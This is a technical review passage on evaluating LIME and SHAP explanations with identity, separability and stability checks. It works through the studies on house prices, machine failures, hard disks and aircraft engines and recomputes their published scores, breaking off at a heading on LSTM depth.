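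The three percentages are not directly comparable, however. Identity tends to be near 0% or 100%, because a method either involves randomness or does not. Separability is close to 100% for almost any method that returns values with many decimals, especially when it is calculated over pairs. Rank stability is about 50% by chance, while the chance level for cluster stability depends on the number and size of the classes. A score of 90% would be very poor for separability by pairs but respectable for rank stability, so averaging the three would make little sense.

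Honegger also acknowledged that the axioms might be too lenient, since LIME and SHAP sometimes received nearly the same percentages, and proposed looking for stricter ones. Honegger suggested comparing individual attributions, because a single distance between whole explanations can hide the feature responsible for a difference. Another suggestion was to test the axioms with people who use explanations, because Honegger had not checked whether they prefer the ones that score well.

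## First results on tabular models, 2018

Honegger applied the three axioms in three experiments, each comparing LIME with a form of SHAP on the same model and the same objects. The first used sale prices of about 21,000 homes in King County, which includes Seattle. The model was an ensemble of 100 gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects errors of the earlier ones. It predicted a home's price from 16 features, such as floor area and latitude, and accounted for 89% of the variance in prices not used in training. Honegger explained 5,355 of its predictions with both LIME's tabular explainer and Tree SHAP.

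The other two experiments used hourly records from 100 machines over one year. The task had five classes, one for no failure and one for the failure of each of four components. Each object had 19 features, including the current sensor readings, their means and standard deviations over the past 24 hours, and counts of recent error messages. Honegger explained 218,115 predictions from boosted trees, again with LIME and Tree SHAP.

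The third model was a feed-forward network, which carries no internal state from one input to the next. Tree SHAP does not work on such a network, so Honegger used Kernel SHAP, which took more than five minutes per explanation. Honegger therefore cut the test set to a random sample of 5,456 objects with the same class proportions. Even so, the explanations took over two weeks on three cloud machines.

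| Data and model | Method | Identity | Separability | Violations | Stability | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, boosted trees | LIME | 0% | 99.9995% | 134 | 99.925% | 4 |
| House prices, boosted trees | Tree SHAP | 100% | 99.9999% | 28 | 100% | 0 |
| Failures, boosted trees | LIME | 0% | 89.84% | 22,163 | 99.925% | 164 |
| Failures, boosted trees | Tree SHAP | 100% | 99.857% | 312 | 99.855% | 316 |
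| Failures, feed-forward network | LIME | 0% | 100% | 0 | 99.523% | 26 |
| Failures, feed-forward network | Kernel SHAP | 100% | 100% | 0 | 99.963% | 2 |

The percentages in the table follow from Honegger's counts. "Stability" means rank stability for house prices and cluster stability for failures.

### Identity, and the puzzle of Kernel SHAP

Tree SHAP passed the identity test for every object and LIME for none, as expected, since only LIME samples at random. LIME's score of 0% does not measure how far its attributions moved between runs.

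Kernel SHAP's 100% result is harder to explain. Nineteen features form 524,286 coalitions, excluding the empty and full ones. Under the current default in the SHAP documentation, the package evaluates 2,086 of them (0.4%). *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) traces instability in Kernel SHAP to the random choice of coalitions, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) also reports that attributions can change while the model and input stay fixed.

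The thesis describes Kernel SHAP as generating all $2^k$ coalitions of $k$ features in one chapter, but as using sampling approximations in an appendix. If Honegger raised the sampling budget enough to cover every coalition, the 100% is correct. The long running time would fit either that or the default budget with a large background set, because the network runs once for each pair of coalition and background row. All 524,286 coalitions with 100 background rows need about as many runs as 2,086 coalitions with 25,000 rows. The thesis gives neither the budget nor the size of the background set.

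A fixed seed would also have produced identical explanations, but under Honegger's rule, a method that needs one fails the identity axiom. The documentation now lists a seed argument, but the mid-2018 entries in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) don't mention a fixed seed for Kernel SHAP.

Honegger may also never have repeated most of the explanations. A second pass over the sample would have taken another two weeks, and the thesis reports using shortcuts for all three axioms on the failure data, which could mean testing only a few objects. If the shortcut was instead to judge from the documentation, Kernel SHAP should have failed if it was sampling. The 100% result remains unexplained, and it is not a reason to expect Kernel SHAP to give the same explanation twice on a window with hundreds of inputs.

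### What the separability percentages count

Honegger checked separability on the house price data by comparing pairs of houses. The 5,355 houses form 5,355 × 5,354 = 28,670,670 ordered pairs, which equals the sum of the violations and passes in the thesis. This total counts each pair twice, once in each order, so LIME's 134 violations come from 67 pairs of houses and SHAP's 28 come from 14.

Counting houses instead of pairs makes the difference between LIME and SHAP easier to see. LIME's 67 pairs involve at most 134 houses, so at least 97.5% of its explanations were unique, compared with at least 99.5% of SHAP's. These minimums differ by about two percentage points, while the published percentages differ only in the fourth decimal place.

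For the failure data, Honegger searched for duplicate explanations and counted objects. LIME produced 22,163 duplicates among 218,115 explanations, so 89.84% passed. The thesis reports 88.69% because Honegger divided the 22,163 violations by the 195,952 passes instead of the total. The same error affects other percentages in the thesis but hardly changes them, because those tests had so few violations.

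LIME's score falls from 99.9995% on house prices to 89.84% on failures partly because the first score counts pairs of explanations and the second counts individual explanations. The failure data contain about 47.6 billion ordered pairs. If each duplicate matched just one other explanation, over 99.9999% of those pairs would pass. LIME's worst separability result would then look as good as SHAP's result on house prices.

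LIME's many duplicates are odd, because fresh random numbers for each object should make them very rare. Honegger may have fixed the seed for this check or rounded the coefficients, but the thesis doesn't mention either. If the seed was fixed, LIME's identity and separability scores come from two different configurations of the method.

Neither method produced any duplicates on the feed-forward network. Honegger suggested that both methods, especially LIME, produce more duplicates as the number of explanations grows. Sample size is a good explanation for SHAP's result. The sample contained 2.5% of the objects, so the chance of drawing both members of a given matching pair was only about 1 in 1,600, and the sample would probably have included no complete pair from SHAP's 312 duplicates.

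The sampling is a poor explanation for the LIME result. LIME's 22,163 duplicates imply at least 11,000 matching pairs, of which about seven should have remained in the sample, or more if the duplicates came in larger groups. The change of model may explain the rest, because boosted trees often give exactly the same output for slightly different readings and neural networks rarely do.

### Rank stability on house prices

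Nearly every house passed the rank-stability check with both methods, so the correlations themselves are more informative:

| Spearman correlation | LIME | Tree SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −0.009 | 0.169 |
| Median | 0.504 | 0.715 |
| Mean | 0.490 | 0.702 |
| Maximum | 0.800 | 0.893 |

The pass rates of 99.925% and 100% are close, and LIME's four violations are very mild, with the lowest correlation only just below zero. But the means differ by 0.21, so for a typical house, the order of the other houses by similarity agreed clearly better with the order of their explanations under SHAP than under LIME.

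Some of SHAP's lead may come from the way the check measures similarity. The distance between two houses includes the difference between their predicted prices, and local accuracy ties SHAP's attributions to the same quantity. If two predictions differ by 400,000 dollars, the 16 differences between their attributions must also sum to 400,000. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the Euclidean distance between the explanations is then at least

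$$\frac{400{,}000}{\sqrt{16}}=100{,}000$$

LIME's coefficients have no such lower bound.

How much this matters depends on the scale of the columns. The standard deviation is about 368,000 for prices, about 42,000 square feet for lot sizes and 0.14 degrees for latitudes. Without rescaling, the predicted price would largely determine which houses count as similar, and latitude would have almost no effect, even though the model's trees split on it most often. Honegger does not say in the thesis whether the columns were rescaled. A fairer comparison would leave the prediction out of the distance and standardise the features.

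Honegger concluded that SHAP's explanations are more interpretable and more accurate than LIME's, and cited as support the user study by Lundberg and Lee, which also favoured SHAP. This is weak confirmation, because with only two methods to rank, a measure that ranked them at random would agree with the user study half the time. The correlations also do not support the claim about accuracy, because they do not measure it.

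### Cluster stability and rare failures

With boosted trees on the failure data, LIME has higher overall stability (99.925%) than SHAP (99.855%). The scores for individual classes, listed below as Jaccard similarities between each predicted class and its matching cluster, show a different pattern.

| Predicted class | Trees, k-means: LIME | Trees, k-means: SHAP | Network, k-means: LIME | Network, k-means: SHAP | Network, Ward: LIME | Network, Ward: SHAP |
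|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.9998 | 0.9993 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 | 0.9974 | 0.9998 |
| Component 1 | 0.9252 | 0.9296 | 0.7368 | 0.9697 | 0.5952 | 0.9697 |
| Component 2 | 0.9270 | 0.9579 | 0.9333 | 1.0000 | 0.8913 | 1.0000 |
| Component 3 | 0.9736 | 0.9929 | 0.9375 | 1.0000 | 0.5306 | 1.0000 |
| Component 4 | 0.9092 | 1.0000 | 0.7826 | 1.0000 | 0.7727 | 1.0000 |

For the trees, SHAP's clusters match better for all four failures, and LIME's only for "no failure". That class decides the overall score because it contains more than 200,000 of the 218,115 objects, so LIME's advantage of 0.0005 there amounts to about a hundred explanations. Giving each class equal weight reverses the ranking, with an average of 0.947 for LIME and 0.976 for SHAP.

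Honegger preferred the scores by class for this reason. That is surely right in predictive maintenance, where engineers want explanations of the failures. LIME and SHAP may not differ much on component 1, where the similarities are 0.925 and 0.930.

On the feed-forward network, SHAP scores higher than LIME in every class, but the failure classes in this sample are small. SHAP's similarity of 0.9998 for "no failure" is possible in a sample of 5,456 only if exactly one explanation is misplaced. SHAP's other three failure clusters match perfectly, so the same explanation must also account for its 0.9697 for component 1, which is 32/33. The model therefore predicted this failure for only 32 or 33 objects. LIME's 0.7368 for component 1 with k-means corresponds to 28/38, so several of its explanations are misplaced, but each one changes the score by a few hundredths.

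The same calculation shows only one misplaced explanation for SHAP on the network, but the thesis reports two stability violations. The thesis seems to count each misplaced explanation twice, once for the cluster that lacks it and once for the cluster that wrongly contains it. If so, LIME's 26 violations are 13 misplaced explanations, which fits its k-means similarities, and its stability is 99.76% instead of 99.52%. Halving the counts does not change the ranking of the two methods.

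Replacing k-means with Ward's method (last two columns of the table) leaves SHAP's scores unchanged but lowers LIME's in every class, from 0.94 to 0.53 for component 3. Honegger took this as further evidence that SHAP is more stable. The result does suggest that SHAP's explanations form more distinct groups, since Ward's method found them without the advantage that k-means gets from the predicted classes. But LIME's explanations of component 3 were the same in both tests, so the drop of 0.41 also shows how much the score depends on the clustering method.

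The results for the trees and the network do not show how the model affects stability, because Honegger also changed the SHAP estimator and reduced the sample to a fortieth of its size between the two experiments.

### Why the LSTM was left out

Honegger had also trained an LSTM on the failure data, and it was the best predictor of the three. The thesis compares the models by F1 score, which combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of actual failures it catches:

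| Class | Boosted trees | Feed-forward network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Component 1 | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.864 |
| Component 2 | 0.917 | 0.916 | 0.955 |
| Component 3 | 0.923 | 0.915 | 0.961 |
| Component 4 | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.911 |

The LSTM had two hidden layers, of 100 and 50 units, and read sequences of 24 hourly steps. It needed only 11 raw features, without the rolling means and other summaries that the other models received. The feed-forward network predicted "no failure" for every object in the test set when Honegger gave it the same raw features.

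Honegger nevertheless excluded the LSTM from the comparison of explanations because its architecture made it "very difficult to apply any explanation methods to it". For DeepExplainer, this was a reasonable judgement in the summer of 2018. According to SHAP's release notes, DeepExplainer first became fully functional on 7 July. Support for LSTM components followed on 12 July and for LSTM dropout on 13 July, about a month before Honegger submitted the thesis on 15 August. A fix for numerical problems with softmax, which Honegger's LSTM used in its output layer, came out on 16 August.

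The architecture was less of an obstacle for LIME and Kernel SHAP, which need only a model's predictions. The thesis describes both as applicable, in theory, to any machine-learning model. Honegger could have flattened each sequence into a row of 24 × 11 = 264 inputs and rebuilt the sequence before each call to the LSTM. Computing time was a more serious difficulty, at least for Kernel SHAP, which already needed five minutes for 19 features. LIME took seconds per explanation on the feed-forward network, so a test of LIME alone may have been practical.

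None of the 2018 scores concern explanations that extend over time. The boosted trees and the feed-forward network received history only as precomputed columns, such as the mean vibration over the past 24 hours. An attribution to that column does not show which hour mattered. An explanation of the LSTM would have had to divide the credit among the hours, and Honegger's experiments do not show whether LIME or SHAP would do so consistently.

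### Early comparisons in healthcare

Elshawi, Sherif and colleagues (2019) applied the same checks to medical data in *Interpretability in healthcare a comparative study of local machine learning interpretability techniques*. They compared LIME, SHAP and Anchors (a method that explains a prediction with an if-then rule) on identity, stability and separability, as well as similarity, execution time and bias detection.

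A longer study by ElShawi, Sherif and colleagues, *Interpretability in healthcare* (2021), added three methods (LORE, ILIME and MAPLE) and a measure of trust. They presented similarity, bias detection, execution time and trust as their own proposals, and also used identity, stability and separability, building on previous work.

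## The first test on a recurrent model, using hard-disk data, 2022 to 2024

About four years after Honegger left out the LSTM, a group at the University of Naples Federico II tested LIME and SHAP explanations of one for identity, stability and separability. *Evaluating eXplainable artificial intelligence tools for hard disk drive predictive maintenance* (Ferraro, Galli and colleagues, 2023), published online in December 2022, compared the two methods on a network that predicts the health of hard disks. Amato and colleagues published an extended abstract with the main scores in 2024. Both papers conclude that SHAP outperforms LIME, but the two methods draw when judged only on those three measures.

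### The disks and their health classes

The data come from Backblaze, a cloud-storage company that publishes daily readings from its drives. *Advanced Analytics on Massive Datasets Using Artificial Intelligence*, Galli's doctoral thesis from the same group, describes how Galli turned the readings into windows. Galli kept only the most common drive model, made by Seagate, which left 29,878 drives, 795 of which failed.

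The LSTM uses nine attributes that each drive records about itself. Four describe the drive's general operation: temperature, hours of operation ("power-on hours"), spin-up time and the rate of errors when the head seeks a track. The others are the read error rate, uncorrectable errors, writes made with the head too far from the disk ("high fly writes"), and two counts of damaged sectors, those the drive has replaced and those it may still have to replace. Galli scaled every attribute to the range from −1 to 1.

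There are four health classes. Drives that never failed are Good throughout. For drives that failed, Galli used a regression tree to divide the last 45 days before failure into Very Fair, Warning and Alert, with Alert closest to failure. The tree predicted the number of sectors awaiting replacement from the number of days left, and the days at which it split became the class boundaries. The classes therefore represent ranges of time left before failure, and a drive can be in Alert without any damaged sectors. In one window that the model correctly classified as Alert, both sector counts were at −1, the bottom of the scale.

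Galli's best model uses a 14-day window to predict the next day's class. Amato and colleagues appear to have used the same window length, since their LIME plots go back 13 steps from the latest reading and their accuracies match those in the thesis. Each window then has 14 × 9 = 126 readings.

Each window starts a day after the previous one, so two consecutive windows from one drive share 13 of their 14 days. A failing drive with 45 daily records produces 32 windows. A score based on thousands of windows may therefore reflect far fewer independent cases.

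### How well the model predicts

The network, with its two stacked LSTM layers of 128 units, comes from de Santo, Galli and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning for HDD health assessment*. Failing drives are rare, so the group balanced the data by copying windows from the smaller classes, as De Donato, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced AI-based approaches in Industry 4.0 of the University of Naples Federico*, explain. Amato and colleagues report these results:

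| Class | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 99.21% | 99.90% | 99.10% |
| Very Fair | 87.80% | 74.40% | 89.60% |
| Warning | 78.10% | 71.80% | 85.40% |
| Alert | 84.42% | 75.50% | 82.00% |

Precision is the share of a class's predictions that are correct, so about one in four Alert predictions is wrong. Recall is the share of a class's windows that are classified correctly. Accuracy for a single class normally means the same as recall, and the two columns nearly agree in Galli's thesis. In the extended abstract, the accuracies are the same as in the thesis, but recall differs from them by up to seven points. The recall and accuracy columns may come from two training runs.

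Amato and colleagues also give an overall accuracy of 98.45% and describe it as a macro average, which would give each class equal weight. But the plain average of the four accuracies is 87.4%. The higher figure must instead weight the classes by size, which makes it possible to work out how common the Good class was. Galli gives an accuracy of 84.49% for all windows from failing drives together. If $p$ is the share of Good windows in the test data, then

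$$99.21\,p+84.49\,(1-p)=98.45,\qquad p\approx0.95$$

Galli's results for windows of 5, 7 and 10 days give the same share, so the test data were far from balanced and the copying must have been limited to the training data. This matters for the stability scores below.

The same results show that the model uses the history in a window. It correctly classified 66% of the windows from failing drives when the windows were 5 days long, 75% when they were 10 days long and 84% when they were 14. An explanation that omits the time steps therefore leaves out something the predictions depend on.

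### Settings for LIME and SHAP

Amato and colleagues gave LIME's RecurrentTabularExplainer the whole training set and gave SHAP's DeepExplainer 4,000 samples, presumably as the background. That is four times the maximum the SHAP package's maintainers recommend, so sampling error in the base value should be small.

The SHAP background samples probably came from a balanced training set with four equal classes. The SHAP plots for two windows that the model classified as Alert have a base value of about 0.25, which means that the model gave the background samples an average Alert probability of about 25%. A balanced set would produce that average, whereas in data where 95% of windows are Good, a model this accurate would give a much lower one. If the background was balanced, three quarters of it came from drives that were about to fail. The attributions would then explain how a drive differs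 from a mostly failing population, while an engineer would more likely want to know how it differs from a healthy drive.

The final values in these plots, 0.274 for the window the model classified correctly and 0.259 for the one it misclassified, are also puzzling. With four classes, the winning class always has a probability of at least 0.25, so the model would have been almost undecided both times. That could happen with a single drive, but it would be odd for two examples from such an accurate model.

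A likelier explanation is that the plots omit part of the attributions. SHAP's plotting functions compute the final value by adding the attributions they receive to the base value. DeepExplainer returns 14 attributions for each disk attribute, one per day, but the plots show only one value for each attribute. If the group averaged over the days instead of summing, the actual outputs would be about 0.25 + 14 × 0.024 = 0.59 and 0.25 + 14 × 0.009 = 0.38, which look more like a confident correct prediction and a doubtful wrong one. Whether the group averaged the days or plotted only one, the plotted attributions would not add up to the prediction, so they would lack the local accuracy that distinguishes SHAP from LIME.

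### Identity and separability

Amato and colleagues report each score as the percentage of test instances that satisfy the metric:

| Metric | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0% | 100% |
| Stability | 95.5% | 85.5% |
| Separability | 100% | 100% |

The identity scores are expected, since LIME samples at random and DeepExplainer with a fixed background does not. SHAP's 100% identity score does not apply to Kernel SHAP, which would have to sample from about $8.5\times10^{37}$ coalitions of the 126 readings.

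Separability does not distinguish the methods. Amato and colleagues suggest that it may not be significant "due to the non-linear nature of the problem", but they do not explain the connection. A simpler explanation is that almost any method that returns numbers with many decimal places passes this check.

### Stability when most drives are healthy

LIME beats SHAP only on stability, by ten percentage points. Stability is also the hardest metric to interpret. Honegger's framework calls for cluster stability when the model is a classifier, but Amato and colleagues do not name a clustering algorithm or describe how they matched clusters to classes. Galli's thesis does not give these details either, because its chapter on explaining the disk model uses SHAP without running the three checks. The choice of algorithm matters because, in Honegger's results, changing it alone could move LIME's score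 for a rare failure by 0.41.

Class imbalance is a bigger problem. Given the 95% share of Good windows and the accuracies above, the model must have predicted Good for about 94% of the test windows. A clustering algorithm that put every explanation into a single cluster would therefore score about 94%, barely below LIME's 95.5%, even if the explanations had nothing to do with the classes.

If the group ran the check on test data with this mix, most of SHAP's errors must be on drives that the model considers healthy. Out of 1,000 windows, the model would assign about 942 to Good and 58 to the other three classes. SHAP's score means that 145 of the 1,000 explanations would be in the wrong cluster. Even if those included all 58 from the smaller classes, the other 87 would be explanations of Good predictions.

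The published scores don't show which method better handles the 58 windows in the smaller classes, which maintenance staff care about most. All 45 of LIME's misplaced explanations could belong to these windows, so LIME could be right for only 13 of them while SHAP is right for all 58. LIME could also be right for all 58 and SHAP for none. Jaccard similarities for each class, as in Honegger's thesis, would have shown which method does better.

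SHAP's errors on Good drives need not be a defect either. Three of the four classes make up only 6% of the data, so an algorithm that has to form four clusters may well split the large class instead of isolating the small ones. If the model predicts Good for several different reasons, accurate explanations make such a split more likely.

LIME's default binning might have the opposite effect. Many readings change little over 14 days, and several attributes stay at one end of their scale for long periods, so many drives would share the same quartiles and receive similar LIME explanations, which are easier to cluster. This would raise LIME's score without improving its explanations.

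Amato and colleagues may also have clustered up to 126 numbers per window for LIME but only nine for SHAP, as in their plots. Reducing 14 days to one number could help SHAP by removing noise or hurt it by cancelling a pattern that distinguishes the classes. They do not say which form they used for the scores.

### Two rankings of the attributes

The extended abstract also has a table of average attributions that the group calculated with a bootstrap. A bootstrap repeatedly draws random samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates a statistic each time to see how much it varies.

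| Attribute | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Spin-up time | 0.58 ± 0.009 | 0.001 ± 0.005 |
| Reallocated sectors | 0.345 ± 0.007 | −0.001 ± 0.008 |
| Read error rate | 0.234 ± 0.006 | −0.001 ± 0.005 |
| High fly writes | 0.082 ± 0.004 | 0.001 ± 0.007 |
| Pending sectors | 0.058 ± 0.004 | −0.001 ± 0.023 |
| Seek error rate | 0.052 ± 0.004 | −0.0004 ± 0.0172 |
| Temperature | 0.04 ± 0.003 | 0.001 ± 0.004 |
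| Uncorrectable errors | 0.035 ± 0.027 | 0.001 ± 0.005 |
| Power-on hours | 0.028 ± 0.038 | 0.001 ± 0.009 |

LIME ranks spin-up time first and power-on hours last. SHAP's column barely ranks the attributes, because every mean is within one standard deviation of zero, but its global bar plot puts power-on hours first, followed by temperature, seek error rate and spin-up time. So SHAP's top two attributes are ninth and seventh in LIME's ranking.

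The attributes with near-zero mean SHAP values may still be important, because positive and negative values cancel in the mean. For example, if a high temperature raises the Alert probability by 0.02 for half the drives and a low temperature lowers it by 0.02 for the other half, temperature affects every prediction but its mean attribution is zero. The bar plot avoids this cancellation by summing absolute values.

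Some cancellation is unavoidable with SHAP because of local accuracy. If the explained windows resemble the background, the differences between the predictions and the base value average about zero, so the nine means also add up to about zero. In the table, their sum is 0.0016. Averaging over the four classes would cause even more cancellation. The class probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever raises one must lower the others by the same total, and the exact Shapley values of any reading add up to zero across the classes. Amato and colleagues do not specify which class or classes the table covers.

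Cancellation does not fully explain why the table and the bar plot differ. Temperature has the smallest deviation in the SHAP column, 0.004, but ranks second in the plot and contributed about 0.02 in one of the two Alert examples. Pending sectors have the largest deviation but are not among the plot's top four. A few extreme values could produce this pattern, because they affect a standard deviation more than an average of absolute values. The plot also leaves out misclassified windows, and the two summaries may treat the days or classes differently.

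All nine means in the LIME column are positive. Signed coefficients would normally include some negative ones, so the group may have averaged absolute values for LIME and signed values for SHAP. The 0.58 for spin-up time is also very large for one reading among 126, and could be a sum over the 14 days. If so, the columns differ in more than the explanation method, and the gap between 0.58 and 0.001 is weak evidence of a difference between LIME and SHAP.

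The two methods agree more closely on individual drives. For the misclassified Alert window, both attribute the error mainly to temperature and power-on hours. For the correctly classified one, LIME's strongest positive contributions come from temperature, power-on hours and the read error rate on various days, and temperature also ranks first in SHAP's explanation. Two windows are too few to establish that the methods generally agree, but they show that LIME can rank power-on hours high in an individual explanation even though they rank last in its average.

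Amato and colleagues mention a comparison with the ground truth from a white-box model, a model simple enough that its true feature effects are known. The extended abstract omits those reference values, so readers cannot tell from it whether LIME's or SHAP's ranking is closer to the truth.

### The case for preferring SHAP

Ferraro and colleagues state that SHAP "outperforms LIME in almost all the considered metrics". On the published figures, this is wrong for the three checks, since SHAP does better on identity, LIME does better on stability, and they tie on separability. One could still prefer SHAP by giving identity more weight, because two different explanations of the same prediction would confuse a technician. But resetting LIME's random seed to the same value before each call would raise its identity score to 100%. The two methods would then differ only on stability, where LIME is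 ahead.

The group also prefers SHAP for the range of explanations it offers. SHAP attributions can describe a single drive, and averages or plots of many attributions can describe the model as a whole. *An explainable artificial intelligence methodology for hard disk fault prediction* (Galli, Moscato and colleagues, 2020) had already used explanation tools on an LSTM for disks to support maintenance decisions. In its plots of many SHAP attributions, Alert predictions went with high values for seek error rate, temperature and spin-up time, and low values for power-on hours. The last result seems backwards, since one would expect old drives to fail, but it may only reflect how drives report their age, because the standardised score for power-on hours usually starts high and falls with use.

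Galli also used SHAP to examine dangerous errors, such as a set of windows that the model classified as Good when the drives were in Alert. Unusually low seek and read error rates had pushed the predictions in the wrong direction. Knowing this helps someone who wants to improve the model, but none of the three checks measures this kind of usefulness.

LIME is less limited to single predictions than the comparison suggests. The bootstrap table contains averages of LIME's coefficients over many windows. In another chapter of the thesis, on the energy ratings of about 100,000 flats in Piedmont, Galli grouped similar flats with k-means and used LIME to explain the centre of each group. The same approach could summarise a disk model, although LIME's random variation would have to be small enough to make those explanations reliable.

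LIME's one clear advantage, according to Amato and colleagues, is that its recurrent explainer shows each attribute's contribution at every time step. This is valuable because the model's accuracy on failing drives depends so heavily on the length of the window. But SHAP's DeepExplainer also calculated an attribution for each of the 126 readings, before the group reduced these attributions to nine. Comparing both methods by attribute and day would therefore have required no further SHAP computation.

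## Tests on aircraft-engine data, 2023 to 2025

The hard-disk study ran LIME and SHAP with only one set of settings each, so its scores mix the effect of the method with the effect of the settings. Two groups working with aircraft-engine data varied some of those settings. Solís-Martín and colleagues, at the University of Seville, changed the value that replaces an absent input. A French group changed the depth of an LSTM and how they prepared its data.

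Both groups used data from C-MAPSS, a NASA program that simulates turbofan engines as they wear out. Their models predict an engine's remaining useful life. Because this is a regression task, stability here means rank stability, the correlation between distances among inputs and distances among explanations.

### Five replacement values on one network

The Seville group's windows contain 20 series. Fourteen are sensor readings such as fuel flow and turbine temperature, four describe flight conditions such as altitude, and two give the class of flight and the engine's health state. The model is a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the window and carries no state from one step to the next. It has about 1.5 million weights and took third place in a 2021 competition on predicting engine life.

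This network is convolutional, not recurrent, but it takes the same kind of input window as an LSTM, and LIME and SHAP use only the model's outputs in either case. Solís-Martín and colleagues left out recurrent models because some of the explanation methods they compared, though not LIME or SHAP, are hard to apply to recurrent cells.

LIME and SHAP explained 256 windows not used to train the network. For each window, they used 1,000 perturbed versions with different segments switched off. Switching off a segment replaces its values with zeros, ones, their mean, uniform noise or normal noise. The paper does not give the number of segments.

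Each engine series is standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a zero stands for an average reading. Suppose a segment contains the readings 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, all about two standard deviations above average. Replacing them with zeros makes the segment look average, while replacing them with the segment's own mean gives 2.0, 2.0 and 2.0, which is close to the original. Replacement by zeros therefore tests whether the network uses the level of a sensor, while replacement by the segment mean tests only whether it uses the small changes within the segment. A series that stays constant throughout a window, such as the class of flight, cannot receive credit under the segment mean because the replacement changes nothing.

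*TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021), which adapts LIME to time series, discusses the same choice and distinguishes local from global means. It also warns that noise unlike the real data can change a model's output arbitrarily. Normally distributed noise has this problem even when its mean and spread match the data, because it jumps from one second to the next, unlike an engine's temperature.

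### Identity follows the replacement value

The scores for the engine data are averages over the 256 windows:

| Replacement value | Identity, LIME | Identity, SHAP | Rank correlation, LIME | Rank correlation, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.554 | 0.226 |
| Ones | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.349 | 0.200 |
| Segment mean | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.130 | 0.033 |
| Normal noise | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.131 | 0.037 |
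| Uniform noise | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.109 | 0.027 |

LIME and SHAP both pass the identity check for every window when the replacement value is zero or one, and for almost none with the other three values. The score therefore depends on the replacement value and hardly at all on which method is used. On the hard disks, identity had seemed to separate LIME (0%) from SHAP (100%).

According to the paper, LIME and SHAP choose at random which segments to switch off. If each run chose afresh, the coefficients would differ slightly between runs even with zeros, and identity would be near 0. A score of 1.000 therefore implies that both runs switched off the same segments, perhaps because the code fixed a seed. The noise must then have come from random numbers that the code did not fix. Fixing those too would presumably have produced 1.000 in all the noise rows, and fixing nothing would have produced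 scores near 0 in every row. The identity scores therefore reflect which random draws the experimenters held constant.

The row for the segment mean does not fit this account. A segment's mean is not random, so two runs with the same segments switched off should agree exactly. Yet on the engine data, the scores differ from those for normal noise by at most 0.008 on any of the study's eight measures, for both LIME and SHAP. Perhaps the software's "mean" option adds noise around the mean, or draws from the same random source in some other way. The paper's description does not explain the result, but readers can look for the answer in the authors' code on GitHub.

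The LIME scores of 0.004, 0.008 and 0.012 in the lower rows correspond to 1, 2 and 3 windows out of 256. The study's second data set, on batteries, may help explain how LIME can give exactly the same explanation twice with fresh noise. There LIME passes the identity test for 6 windows with the segment mean, 6 with normal noise and 7 with uniform noise, and the separability scores are 1.000, 1.000 and 0.999. If those windows all shared one explanation, 6 of them would form 15 matching pairs out of 32,640, and 7 would form 21. Separability would then be 0.9995 and 0.9994, which round to the published 1.000 and 0.999.

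An explanation with every coefficient at zero would produce this pattern. LIME's penalty can push all the coefficients to zero when the replacements barely change the prediction. SHAP's regression has no such penalty, and SHAP does not pass for any window in these rows. The few passes under noise may therefore be cases in which LIME set every coefficient to zero, though this is only an inference from rounded figures.

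The other data sets also contain results that randomness in LIME and SHAP cannot explain. On vibration data from bearings, SHAP scores 0.0 for identity with zeros but 1.0 with ones. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction back through the network by a fixed rule and without sampling, scores 1.0 on the engines, 0.441 on the batteries and 0.0 on the bearings. Tiny differences in a graphics card's arithmetic could cause such failures. So could a division by zero, because most software treats an undefined result as unequal to itself. A low identity score may therefore reflect a numerical fault, so it is worth checking the attributions before blaming the sampling.

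### Why zeros give higher rank correlations

LIME has a higher mean correlation than SHAP under every replacement value on both the engine and battery data. On the battery data, the means are 0.601 for LIME and 0.176 for SHAP when the replacement value is one. On the bearing data, LIME's mean is higher under four of the five replacement values, but all ten correlations lie between −0.05 and 0.11, so neither method's explanations follow the inputs to any useful extent there.

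The replacement value matters about as much as the method. SHAP with zeros (0.226) does better than LIME with noise (0.131 or less). A simple linear model shows why. Let the output be $\sum_j w_j x_j$, and let $r_j$ be the value that replaces $x_j$. Switching off segment $s$ lowers the output by

$$\Delta_s(x)=\sum_{j\in s} w_j\,(x_j-r_j)$$

For two windows $x$ and $y$ with the same fixed replacement, whether zeros or ones, the replacement cancels in the difference:

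$$\Delta_s(x)-\Delta_s(y)=\sum_{j\in s} w_j\,(x_j-y_j)$$

The explanations then differ only because the windows differ, so two windows with similar readings necessarily get similar attributions. With noise, the replacements $r_j$ are different for each window and do not cancel. Averaging over 1,000 perturbed versions shrinks the leftover term but does not remove it. When the true differences between explanations are small, this term can put the distances in the wrong order.

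With the segment mean, the attribution depends only on movements around the mean. Two windows at very different levels can then receive similar explanations, so the distance between inputs, which mostly reflects their levels, poorly predicts the distance between explanations.

LIME's correlation is lower when switched-off sensors are set to one than when they are set to zero (0.349 against 0.554), although the formula predicts no difference. This is presumably because the real network is not linear. A value of one is one standard deviation above average, so using it for every switched-off sensor makes all those readings unusual at once, and the network may respond unpredictably.

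SHAP's correlations in the lower three rows, 0.027 to 0.037, are close to chance. Unrelated explanations would score about 0.012 with 256 windows if the lists of distances include each window's distance to itself, as the published formula suggests. The correlations are therefore little evidence that SHAP gave similar explanations for similar engines.

LIME's lead is harder to explain. SHAP may need more than 1,000 samples because it has no penalty to suppress sampling errors, so the lead might shrink with more samples. The SHAP implementation may also be wrong. The formula that Solís-Martín and colleagues print for the SHAP weight lacks the factor $|z'|$, the size of the coalition. With six inputs, coalitions of one and of five should both have a weight of 1/6, but the printed formula gives 1/6 and 5/6. This may be a misprint, but if the code follows it, the attributions are not Shapley values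 and the comparison is weak evidence about SHAP.

### LSTMs with one to four layers

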